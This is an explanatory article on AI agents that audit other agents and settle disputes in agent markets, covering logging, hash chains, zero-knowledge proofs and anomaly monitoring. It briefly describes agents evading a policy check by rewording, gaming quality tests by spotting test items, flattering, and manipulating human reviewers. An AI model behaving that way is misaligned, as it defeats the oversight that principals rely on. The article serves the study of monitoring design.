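# AI agents that audit other agents and settle disputes in multi-agent markets

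## Agent markets and the case for automated oversight

Automated oversight of agent markets is the proposal that AI systems should monitor deals between other AI systems, explain what happened when a deal goes wrong, and settle any disputes. It responds to a new practice in which firms and individuals let software built on language models search for goods, negotiate prices, place orders and delegate parts of a job to other software, sometimes without a person approving each step. When two such programs deal with each other, there may be no human witness on either side. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that people will often be unable to supervise this trade as it happens, and that AI agents may have to do part of the supervising.

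### Agents, principals and markets

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observe the result, and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other programs. A program that sends a document to a language model and files the answer has no loop, so the report does not count it as an agent. The loop lets an agent try a second supplier when the first refuses. It also means nobody can list in advance everything a broadly instructed agent might do.

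In an agent market, AI agents acting for different principals trade goods, services or tasks. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that answers for the agent. Fines and dismissal can't deter an agent, so a dispute between two agents is in practice a dispute between their principals. Trade in tasks matters here because an agent that accepts a job can pass it on to another agent, and the customer may never find out.

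Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small agent market that the company ran for a week among staff in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled in an office chat channel, and no person could approve a deal or step in. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

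Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, one of them real. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Among items that sold in at least two copies, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. But participants rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

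The participants were colleagues trading ping-pong balls and plush toys, and Anthropic, which sells the model, designed and reported the trial. A poor bargain also breaks no rule. But the people who did worse had not noticed a loss and so had no reason to complain, which means a procedure that relied on complaints would have found nothing. Detecting the difference required comparing deals across the whole market. Anthropic also wrote that trading without human sign-off did not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents, and that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist.

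Outside such trials, trade between agents on both sides is still rare. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, report that, as of mid-2026, most public-facing agents have narrow tasks and strict limits. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people negotiate for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates, mostly with human carriers. Much of the argument for automated oversight is therefore about a market that its proponents expect but few people have seen yet.

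### An invented sale

An invented sale will serve as a running example. A buyer's agent pays $2,000 for 10,000 labelled records, each a piece of data with a category attached. The contract allows at most 5% errors. The seller's agent subcontracts all the labelling to a third agent. When the records arrive, the buyer checks 200 of them and finds 24 wrong.

The buyer found errors in 24 of the 200 records it sampled, or 12%. If the rest of the delivery has the same error rate, about 1,200 records are wrong, but the contract allows only 500. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If exactly 5% of the records were wrong and the buyer chose its 200 at random, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would contain 24 or more errors.

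The seller can still dispute the claim. The buyer may have picked the suspicious-looking records first, or the two sides may sincerely disagree about what a correct label is. Reid and colleagues illustrate such a disagreement with an order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026, which one agent reads as 18 bags on 7 March and the other as 18 crates on 3 July. The seller may also blame the labelling agent, which may reply that nobody told it about the 5% limit. The sum at stake would barely pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time.

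### Auditors and arbiters

An auditor agent examines the conduct of other agents and reports breaches. An arbiter agent rules on disputes based on the evidence it receives. In the sale, an auditor might notice, before any complaint, that the labelling agent had put the same category on several thousand records in a row. An arbiter would act only after the buyer contested the delivery, taking evidence from both sides and deciding who keeps the $2,000.

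An auditor can check every transaction, and a false alarm takes someone time to dismiss, whereas an arbiter's error takes money from the party that was in the right. The market's operator can install an auditor without the participants' consent, but an arbiter is of little use unless both sides have agreed to accept its decisions. One reason to keep the roles separate is that an auditor that ruled on the breaches it had flagged would be judging its own accusations. Both roles depend on an AI judge, meaning any AI model that assesses another system's output or conduct, so both are subject to that model's mistakes.

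### The argument from speed and volume

Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite the precedent of high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Automated trading helped cause the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased roughly $1 trillion from American stock markets. They expect something similar in ordinary bargaining. If everyone has an assistant that negotiates, each user gains from letting it bargain faster and more often, and the number of negotiations grows far beyond what people could follow. Harm may then spread before anyone investigates.

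Investigating violations also adds to the workload. By their account, an agent may break a rule because of a fault in the language model, the software around it, the data it received or its safeguards. Its user may also have made a malicious request, another agent may have attacked it, or the problem may have arisen from the interaction itself. Liability may depend on which of these happened, so someone has to investigate each case.

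Requiring human approval for every deal in a busy market may produce a complete record of approvals but very little checking. In what Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation, people who review a fast stream of automated output tend to trust it too much, tire of repeated requests and end up approving by reflex. Over time, they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. Oversight saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

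None of this applies yet to a market the size of Project Deal, where one person could have read all 186 deals in the week they took. Speed is also partly a matter of choice. Reid and colleagues list a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market as one possible control. This would give people time to react, but would remove some of the convenience that makes agents attractive. Volume is harder to address through design, because a delay can hold a payment for review but does not provide a person to review it.

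### The three-tier design

Tomašev and colleagues propose oversight in three tiers. AI overseers watch market activity in real time, enforce basic rules automatically, and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole market. Flagged cases can go to automated adjudication systems, which may place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather the relevant data. Human experts see only cases that are unusually complex, novel or high-stakes.

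In the sale, an overseer would flag the delivery once the buyer's check came back at 12%. An adjudication system would freeze the $2,000, if it still could, and collect the contract, the three agents' messages and the disputed records. A person would step in only if, for example, the contract did not define an error.

The proposal is less settled than this account suggests. It implies that the adjudication systems would decide every dispute that never reaches a human expert, which would be the great majority. Later in the same paper, the authors describe the design with people as the second tier. Automated protocols freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a transaction, and human reviewers then handle the hard cases. This version does not mention a machine that adjudicates. The difference matters because a mistaken hold does limited damage if someone can lift it, while a ruling moves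 money. The authors also call AI agents "preliminary judges", which is closer to the more cautious second version.

Both versions rely on tamper-proof ledgers of what agents did and standard audit trails that people and machines can read. The authors think these records make the question of who is liable tractable but do not settle it.

They also write that oversight agents "cannot be effective on their own" and need a broader framework of governance. This includes regulators who can punish bad actors, revoke their credentials and shut them out of the network, and perhaps laws against dealing with unregistered agents. In the sale, for example, an auditor may correctly identify the labelling agent as careless, but the finding changes nothing if the agent's owner can register it again the next morning under a new name. They warn that any safeguards must also allow for the known flaws of current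 agents, including invented facts, a tendency to flatter and vulnerability to adversarial manipulation. An overseer built on a language model can have the same flaws. They recommend small supervised pilots, such as managing the energy grid of a university campus, before anyone relies on these arrangements at scale.

### Four layers of defence

The idea of a surrounding framework takes a more definite shape in a second Google DeepMind paper by several of the same people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, begin from a different worry, namely that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task that people routinely do) might first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents that trade skills with one another. Their answer is defence in depth, on the view that no single measure is likely to be enough. It has four layers:

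- Market design sets the rules of trade, such as identities that link each agent to a legal owner, automatic halts when activity turns abnormal, and bonds that a misbehaving agent forfeits.
- Baseline agent safety covers what each agent must satisfy before it may enter, including resistance to attack and a reliable way to switch it off.
- Monitoring and oversight consists of real-time tracking of risks, independent human overseers with power to intervene, continual testing by simulated attackers, and tools for reconstructing failures.
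- Regulatory mechanisms lie outside the market and include liability law, standards, insurance and international coordination.

The paper discusses auditor agents under monitoring and oversight and, unexpectedly, arbiters under market design. The authors want to use smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment once certain conditions hold, to check whether an agent has done its task. Such a program can count 10,000 records but cannot tell whether the labels are right, so an AI judge would receive the work and the contract terms and return a pass or a fail. In the sale, the program would release or withhold the money based on that verdict, with no hearing at which the seller's agent could object to the sample. In a footnote, the authors add that such judges need protection from manipulation, should come from independent bodies and should undergo strict performance assessments.

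Their treatment of bonds gives both roles to one overseer, which finds the fault and decides what follows from it. An agent deposits money before it takes on a high-consequence task, and loses it if "an independent AI overseer" verifies that it acted maliciously or negligently. Even people disagree about what counts as negligence, and an agent's principal would want some way to contest the judgement.

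Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect a market only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. This is hard to achieve if one company's language model labels the records, audits the labelling and then judges the dispute, because a single blind spot could affect all three steps. Tomašev and colleagues also do not treat human reviewers as a guaranteed last resort, warning that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

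### Who could appoint them

Both DeepMind papers describe a hypothetical market whose designer can equip it with overseers. Reid and colleagues ask who can act, and sort deployments into three governance tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the buyer, the seller and the labeller were departments of one firm, its managers could appoint an auditor and an arbiter, give both access to every record, and overrule them. A ruling would be a management decision about an internal budget. Reid and colleagues caution that firms can misjudge whether they belong in this tier, because a company that built its service for human customers leaves it as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

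Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or a single intermediary such as an online marketplace may set them as terms of entry. The agreement has to appoint any auditor or arbiter. Reid and colleagues suggest that it name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow cancellation periods for high-value commitments, but they note that contesting a deal this way works only at human speed. An AI arbiter is meant to remove that limit. The agreement also has to give auditors access to each member's logs, which otherwise stay within that member's organisation. Without such terms, the buyer is in a weak position because an organisation cannot reverse a commitment on its own once it has reached another organisation.

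Open environments have no central authority. Agents meet over public infrastructure, strangers distrust each other by default, and common rules exist only where participants have voluntarily adopted them. Nobody can appoint an auditor who can see the whole environment or an arbiter whose decisions bind everyone. Two principals could still name an arbiter in their contract before they trade, which would in effect create a two-member federation.

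The invented sale can fall into more than one of these tiers. Suppose the buyer and seller met on a marketplace with its own arbiter, and the seller's agent then hired the labelling agent from the open internet. The marketplace could rule between the buyer and seller and enforce the result, but it could not make the labelling agent's owner hand over a record of how the labels were produced.

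## The record an auditor needs

Even if the labelling agent's owner agreed to open its files, the files might not settle the dispute. Software that runs an agent can keep a trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls, results and, where available, written reasoning. Developers mostly use traces to find bugs, and a trace that is good enough for that can still lack the one detail needed to decide a dispute. Someone reconstructing the invented sale months later has to establish which agents acted, for whom and with what permission, what information each had, and what each passed on to the next.

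### What a usable record contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor has to reach, written as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the conclusion that the action complied with a rule or broke it, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against tampering. If the record cannot supply all five, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

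The record must include the details of each action as well as a list of everything the agent did. Suppose a labelling agent calls tools 10,000 times, and an auditor needs five fields for each call: the time, the tool, the record it received, the label it returned and the model version. A log that names only the tool covers every call but preserves just one of the five fields, so it would show little more than how often the agent used each tool.

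Context includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those details, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or the agent evaded the check.

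In this scheme, a rule may be satisfied, violated or undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many entries there are. Suppose the marketplace requires sellers to pass quality limits on to their subcontractors. If nobody kept the text of the seller's instruction to the labelling agent, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the seller complied.

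The proposition covers only rules that a program can check against recorded fields. A program may be able to check whether the seller passed on the 5% limit, but it usually can't check whether a particular label is correct. Nian and colleagues leave open how complete a record must be in practice, how several firms with partial logs could reach a joint verdict, and how to reconcile detailed records with privacy laws that limit the collection of personal data. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

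Keeping a detailed record need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues built and tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed entry. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis captured only part of the chain of delegation behind each call. In the sale, its record of the labelling agent's work would be better than its record of who had asked for that work.

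The same group studied what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Their method uses a secret key to slightly bias an agent's choice of words, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, the agent-level figure was much lower, at 21.5% to 24.5%, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. A one-word label leaves little room for such a signal, so the method would probably not help much in the sale.

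### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, so that tools from different companies can read the same logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend these formats to AI agents. A span is the record of one operation, with its timing and named fields. When the seller's agent gives the labelling agent a job, the software emits a span for the handover. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools, advises that the seller's agent emit this span and that the labelling agent then emit spans under its own name. An agent without a name appears as "Unknown".

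The only fields required in every handover span are the type of operation and the AI provider. The provider field reflects the software's best knowledge and may differ from the company that supplied the model. The agent's name, identifier and version are required only if they are available. The agent's instructions and the messages it read and wrote are optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A trace of the sale with only the default fields might therefore show when the seller's agent called the labelling agent, which model answered and how many tokens it used, but it would not show whether the request mentioned the 5% limit.

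Switching on the optional fields would capture the request but leave other gaps. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, from TinyFish's company newsletter, points out that the conventions have fields for a tool call's arguments and result but none for who authorised the agent, whether a person approved the call, or whether the call stayed within the agent's permissions. The agent fields also include no hash or signature, so a separate mechanism has to protect the record against tampering.

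OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software keep using the older version of the conventions by default, so the buyer's and seller's logs may use different names for the same field. According to TrueFoundry (2026), a software vendor, the conventions still had "Development" status on 21 August 2026 and their new repository had no official release.

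### Exposing later changes

Few agent systems protect their logs. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The usual tool for protecting them is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even one character produces a different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two inputs that share a hash.

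Suppose the log of the sale has four entries:

- e₁: the buyer's and seller's agents agree on 10,000 records, at most 5% errors and a price of $2,000.
- e₂: the seller's agent instructs the labelling agent.
- e₃: the labelling agent returns the labelled records.
- e₄: the seller's agent delivers them to the buyer.

In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
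h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)
h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

Suppose the instruction in e₂ did not mention the 5% limit, and the seller inserts it after the buyer complains. The new e₂ no longer produces h₂. If the seller replaces h₂, h₃ no longer fits, and if it replaces h₃, h₄ no longer fits. But the seller can recalculate all three hashes to make the new chain consistent. Only someone who kept the old h₄ can detect the change, so the seller has to give that hash to an outsider before the dispute begins. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above unsigned chains because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. Even so, a seller that holds its own signing key can sign the rewritten version.

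A Merkle tree arranges the same hashes in pairs:

a₁ = H(e₁), a₂ = H(e₂), a₃ = H(e₃), a₄ = H(e₄)
b₁ = H(a₁, a₂), b₂ = H(a₃, a₄)
R = H(b₁, b₂)

The final hash, R, is the root. To prove that e₂ was in the log, the seller reveals e₂, a₁ and b₂. An arbiter who already has R calculates a₂ from e₂, then b₁, then the root, and compares the result with R. If the seller has altered e₂, the two hashes will differ. The arbiter doesn't need to see the other three entries. In the chain above, checking e₂ against h₄ would also require e₃ and e₄. The advantage grows as the log gets longer, since a proof for one entry among 128 needs only seven accompanying hashes.

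In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a tracing system on this principle. Each agent signs its prompts, responses, tool calls and results, and sends them to a regulator's database. Once 128 records arrive, the regulator checks the signatures, combines the valid records into a Merkle tree and writes the root to a permissioned blockchain, a shared ledger open only to approved organisations. The records stay in the database. In a dispute, the system retrieves the relevant records, uses Merkle proofs to check them against the ledger and compares their contents with the market's rules.

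In the paper's tests, the median time from a full batch to a final ledger entry stayed below 174 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took less than 323 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a batch takes to fill with 128 records, which might be hours in a quiet market. Until the batch is full, the regulator could delete a record without creating a mismatch with the ledger.

### False and missing entries

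None of this shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the labelling agent records that a person checked every label, the entry gets a hash and a signature whether or not anyone did. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that signatures cannot guarantee truthful data, although signatures do identify the agent that submitted a false record. Signing an old log provides even weaker evidence because, as Nian and colleagues point out, the protection starts at signing and cannot reveal what the log's owner changed before then.

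Hashes cannot show that a log is complete either, because an entry that nobody added leaves no broken link. The labelling agent might run the job twice and submit only the tidier log. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that agents mark the beginning and end of each phase. Hu and colleagues would take part of an agent's deposit if it failed to submit a record, but the regulator would first have to know that a record was due.

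Two parties with opposing interests can partly make up for this by each keeping a record of the same exchange. When the labelling agent receives its instruction, it could sign a hash of the text and return the signed hash as a receipt. The seller could not later add the 5% limit, because the new text would not match the receipt, and the labelling agent could not deny receiving the original. Receipts don't help if the two collude, or if the disputed event happened entirely within one company.

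### Who acted, and for whom

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the data, but it does not by itself show who. In Hu and colleagues' system, a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for identities) gives each agent a certificate that links its key to a verified identity.

The identity must also be traceable to someone responsible for the agent. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that regulators should require a log entry at every handover between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions and outputs, and the developer that built it. Srinivasan also argues that without a verifiable identity, even perfect logs cannot connect a harmful action to the party responsible. But in a sale, the developer is often the wrong party to pursue. The buyer wants its $2,000 back from the seller, even if the seller's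 agent runs on another company's language model.

A further signed statement is needed to bind an agent to its principal. The buyer's company might sign a mandate that lets the agent holding a particular key spend up to $2,500 on labelled data before the end of the month. The agent would attach the mandate to its order, and the seller would check the certificate, the mandate and the signature on the order before accepting. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent which delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. The labelling agent could then read the 10,000 records but not spend the seller's money.

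A mandate limits what an agent may do, but it doesn't prove that the agent did what its principal wanted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can trick an agent that holds valid credentials into misusing them. The resulting order would carry a genuine signature and might fall within the mandate.

Common standards for all this are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authentication as a core research priority. On 5 February it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on subjects including identification, auditing and non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops a party from denying its own actions.

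Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a NIST plan to make each action traceable to the agent's identity and from there to the person who delegated the permission. NIST wants to adapt existing standards where it can, including OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. NIST's concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026.

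### Reports along a delegation chain

The buyer can tell from identity and mandates whom it is dealing with, but in the sale it has no contract with the labelling agent's owner. The seller may also want to keep its supplier secret, and the three companies may monitor their agents in incompatible ways. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that each agent monitor only the agent it hired.

The buyer's agent is A, the seller's agent is B and the labelling agent is C. B monitors C's work and summarises it in a short report. In one example, the report contains a completed subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. B signs the report and sends it to A along with its own progress update. The signed report is an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that an event took place or that a claim is true. A checks B's ability to inspect C, for example by requiring a trusted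 third party to certify B's monitoring process, but does not inspect C directly.

When B delivers the finished work, it includes the whole chain of signed attestations. A checks B's own work, then uses the attestations to check that B verified C's part. Each additional subcontractor adds another round of checking. Responsibility follows the contracts, so B cannot escape a claim by blaming C. The buyer would claim against the seller, and the seller would claim against the labelling agent's owner.

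In the sale, the seller's agent might sign a statement giving a quality score of 0.96. The signature would tie the seller to that figure, which would look doubtful once the buyer's sample came back with 12% errors. But it would not show whether the seller's agent had checked 1,000 records or none. The seller also has a reason to report favourably on its own supplier, because it gets paid only if the buyer accepts the work. Certifying the seller's process does not remove that motive. The buyer could test the score more directly by asking which records the seller had checked and what it found, then rechecking some of them.

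### Proof without disclosure

The seller may refuse such a request because the records it used for checking are confidential. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data.

Suppose the seller keeps 500 test records with answers from human experts. It mixes them into each job to test its suppliers, so it cannot publish the answers. It wants to show the buyer that the labelling agent matched at least 475 of them, or 95%. The proof could work as follows:

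1. Before the job, the seller sends the buyer a Merkle root of the expert answers. This fixes the answers without disclosing them.
2. After the job, the seller sends a second root that fixes the labelling agent's answers to the same 500 records.
3. Both sides agree on a short program that checks the two sets of answers against their roots, counts the matches and returns "pass" if there are at least 475.
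4. The seller runs the program privately. Its proving software translates every step of the calculation into equations and encodes the private values as polynomials.
5. The buyer's software checks the proof against the program and the two roots.

Many proof systems check a calculation by testing an equation between polynomials. The equation holds everywhere if every step of the calculation is correct but fails at almost every point if even one step is false, so a test at one randomly chosen point will almost certainly expose a cheat. The prover also mixes in random values to hide the data at the point tested. The buyer learns that the program returned "pass" for the data behind those two roots and nothing more about the answers.

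Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a zk-SNARK, a kind of proof that is short and quick to check. Even a valid proof would not show that the human experts were right, or that the labelling agent had treated the 500 test records like all the others. If the agent had recognised the test records, it could have labelled them carefully and guessed the rest.

Most of the computation falls to the prover, who needs far more of it to generate a proof than to run the program. The amount grows with the number of steps. Counting matches among 500 answers is a small calculation, but proving that a particular language model produced all 10,000 labels would mean proving every arithmetic operation inside the model, which can run to billions for each word it generates. Tomašev and colleagues expect extra delay and computing costs but give no figures. They suggest cheap checks for routine tasks and stronger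 ones for critical tasks, and worry that poorer users could be unable to afford safety. For a $2,000 sale, it may be simpler to show the 500 answers to an arbiter in confidence.

### The log of the invented sale

The three agents in the sale would need to record only part of what they did. The record would need at least the following entries, each signed by the party or parties that made it.

| Entry | Dispute that becomes undecidable without it |
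|---|---|
| The contract both agents accepted, including the 5% limit and the definition of an error | Whether an error rate of 12% breaches the contract |
| Each principal's mandate to its agent | Whether the buyer's agent had permission to spend $2,000, and whether the seller's agent could hire a subcontractor |
| The seller's instruction to the labelling agent, with a signed receipt | Whether the labelling agent knew about the 5% limit |
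| The labelling agent's tool calls, with each input, label and model version | How the wrong labels arose |
| A hash of the file the labelling agent returned | Whether the seller's agent altered the labels afterwards |
| A hash of the file the buyer received, with the time of delivery | Whether the buyer tested the file that the seller delivered, and whether it complained in time |
| The buyer's check: how it chose the 200 records, which they were, and which labels it rejected | Whether 12% is a fair estimate for the whole delivery |

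A missing entry may affect some claims but not others. If the record lacked the instruction to the labelling agent, an arbiter could still decide between the buyer and the seller, because their contract sets the limit and the seller is responsible for its subcontractor. But the seller's claim against the labelling agent's owner would fail for lack of evidence, so the seller would bear the loss even if the agent had ignored a clear instruction.

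The entry for the buyer's check needs particular care because the buyer has an interest in the result and could draw several random samples, then report only the worst. To prevent this, the buyer and seller could each choose a secret number before delivery and exchange hashes of them. After delivery they would reveal the numbers, and an agreed program would use their sum to select the 200 records. Neither side could control the selection alone, and an arbiter could repeat it exactly.

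## Continuous monitoring by auditor agents

If the marketplace lets an auditor agent read the record as entries arrive, the auditor may find the bad labels while the labelling agent is still working, early enough for the seller to replace it. But an auditor that reads every entry also raises many false alarms, and some breaches do not show in any single transaction.

### From event to decision

Monitoring starts with fixed rules, because they take little computation to check and need no interpretation. When the buyer's agent places its $2,000 order, a program can confirm that the agent's certificate is valid and that the amount is within its $2,500 mandate. If the order fails either check, the program can block it immediately.

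The next stage looks for conduct that breaks no fixed rule but departs from the usual pattern. One suitable test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses to monitor groups of agents. The auditor updates a running total after each measurement:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + Z_t − μ − δ)

Here Z_t is the latest measurement, μ is its normal value and δ is an allowance for small fluctuations. When S_t reaches a threshold h, the auditor raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

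Suppose the seller gives the auditor the expert answers to its 500 test records, and each batch of 1,000 labels contains 50 of them. Two errors in 50 are normal, δ is 1 and h is 8. An agent that gets 12% of its labels wrong makes about six errors per batch, which adds 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 to the total. The total rises to 3, 6 and then 9, so it passes h after 3,000 of the 10,000 records and triggers the alarm. If one bad batch is followed by normal ones, the total rises to 3 and then falls by 1 per batch to 0, with no alarm.

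A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to catch a real problem. Alqithami's system raises the threshold automatically when the alarm rate exceeds a set target. The adjustment counts both true and false alarms, so a wave of real breaches would also make the auditor less sensitive.

An AI judge then reads the traces behind each alarm. Suppose an agent triggered the alarm by giving several thousand records in a row the same label. The judge might drop the case if it finds that the records arrived sorted by category, but it could hold the payment or escalate the case to a person if it finds that the agent stopped opening records after the first few hundred.

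In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues make the response to a failure depend mainly on whether anyone can undo the damage. If a reversible subtask fails, the system can automatically give the work to another agent. If an irreversible, high-stakes task fails, the system should stop immediately or call in a human overseer. The seller can have bad labels redone, but the buyer may struggle to recover $2,000 once the seller has withdrawn it, so the payment should be held.

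Automatic responses can also cause problems. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a task can be passed repeatedly between barely qualified agents, and how a single failure can trigger a cascade of reassignments. They suggest waiting periods before a task returns to auction and higher fees for frequent reassignment.

### Five choices in monitoring

The auditor's access depends on what the parties have agreed to show it. Tomašev and colleagues describe five axes of monitoring, each with a lighter and a more intensive option.

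| Axis | Lighter option and its cost | More intensive option and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Check only the finished work. This is cheap, but finds errors after the agent has made them all. | Track intermediate results, methods and resources. This finds errors sooner but produces much more data to store and read. |
| Observability | Infer progress from side effects, such as new files in a shared folder. This is unintrusive but imprecise, and fails if the work happens elsewhere. | Request status reports or receive a live stream of events. This is more precise, but both sides need a compatible interface. |
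| Transparency | Observe only inputs and outputs. This works with closed systems but reveals little about causes. | Inspect reasoning, memory and decision logic. This helps with diagnosis, but suppliers may refuse, and stated reasoning may not match what drove the action. |
| Privacy | Have the agent disclose its data. This makes checking easy but can expose personal data and trade secrets. | Use cryptography to check hidden data. This protects secrets but requires much more computation. |
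| Topology | Monitor only the agent one has hired. This needs a single agreement but leaves subcontractors out of sight. | Rely on signed attestations from each agent about the next. This covers the chain, but only as well as each agent checks its own supplier. |

The cryptographic option includes the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier and homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on encrypted data. The labelling agent could run an agreed quality check on encrypted labels and return a result that only the seller could decrypt.

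Tomašev and colleagues want the parties to agree on monitoring terms before work begins, including how often the agent reports, who inspects its data and what stays private. A good reputation may justify lighter monitoring, although an agent can build one by accepting only easy jobs. They note that for very small tasks, negotiating and checking may cost more than the work is worth.

The seller hired its labelling agent from the open internet and probably cannot inspect the agent's reasoning. It can still ask for ten deliveries of 1,000 records, and checking each delivery would give it much of the benefit of monitoring the process.

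### The base-rate problem

An auditor can be accurate on individual transactions and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Consider a market with 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are breaches. The auditor has a recall of 95%, so it flags 950 breaches and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest transactions, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is therefore

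950 / (950 + 9,990) = 950 / 10,940 ≈ 8.7%.

More than nine in ten flagged transactions are honest. A modest gain in recall would barely raise precision, which would be only 9.1% even if the auditor caught every breach. Raising precision to 50% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

If the marketplace held every flagged payment until a person had reviewed it, almost 10,000 honest trades a day would be delayed. At ten minutes per case, the reviews would take about 1,820 hours a day, or 228 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of the cases would be false alarms, and reviewers start to approve payments by reflex when they see mostly false alarms.

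A second stage can first remove many of these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI judge reads the 10,940 flagged traces and keeps 90% of the real breaches and 5% of the honest transactions. The result depends heavily on whether the judge makes different mistakes from the first stage.

| Arrangement | Real breaches kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
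| First stage only | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% |
| Judge keeps 5% of false alarms | 855 | about 500 | 63% | 85.5% |
| Judge shares the first stage's blind spots and keeps 50% | 855 | 4,995 | 14.6% | 85.5% |

In the better case, the human workload falls to about 226 hours, or 28 people, but another 95 breaches are missed and there is some delay. At 30 seconds per trace, one copy of the judge would need 91 hours to read a day's cases, so the market would need at least four copies to keep up. 100 copies could read them all in under an hour. A flagged payment would then usually wait for seconds or minutes, and only cases that reached a person would wait for hours.

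### Random checks

Neither stage covers transactions that raised no alarm. The marketplace can check some of these at random after payment, without delaying anyone. Random checks are a poor way to catch individual breaches. If the auditor checked 1% of all transactions at random, its 10,000 daily checks would find about ten breaches.

Random checks are more useful for measuring what the auditor misses, but they are slow. In the example, 50 breaches remain among 989,060 unflagged transactions, or about one in 19,800. Checking 10,000 of these a day would uncover a missed breach every two days on average. The marketplace would need about 20 days to find ten, which would still give only a rough estimate of the auditor's recall.

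They also deter repeat offenders. If the marketplace checks each transaction with a probability of 1%, an agent has a 37% chance of getting away with 100 breaches and a 5% chance with 300. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes random re-tests of the agents themselves, with a probability that grows over time:

p = 1 − e^(−μt)

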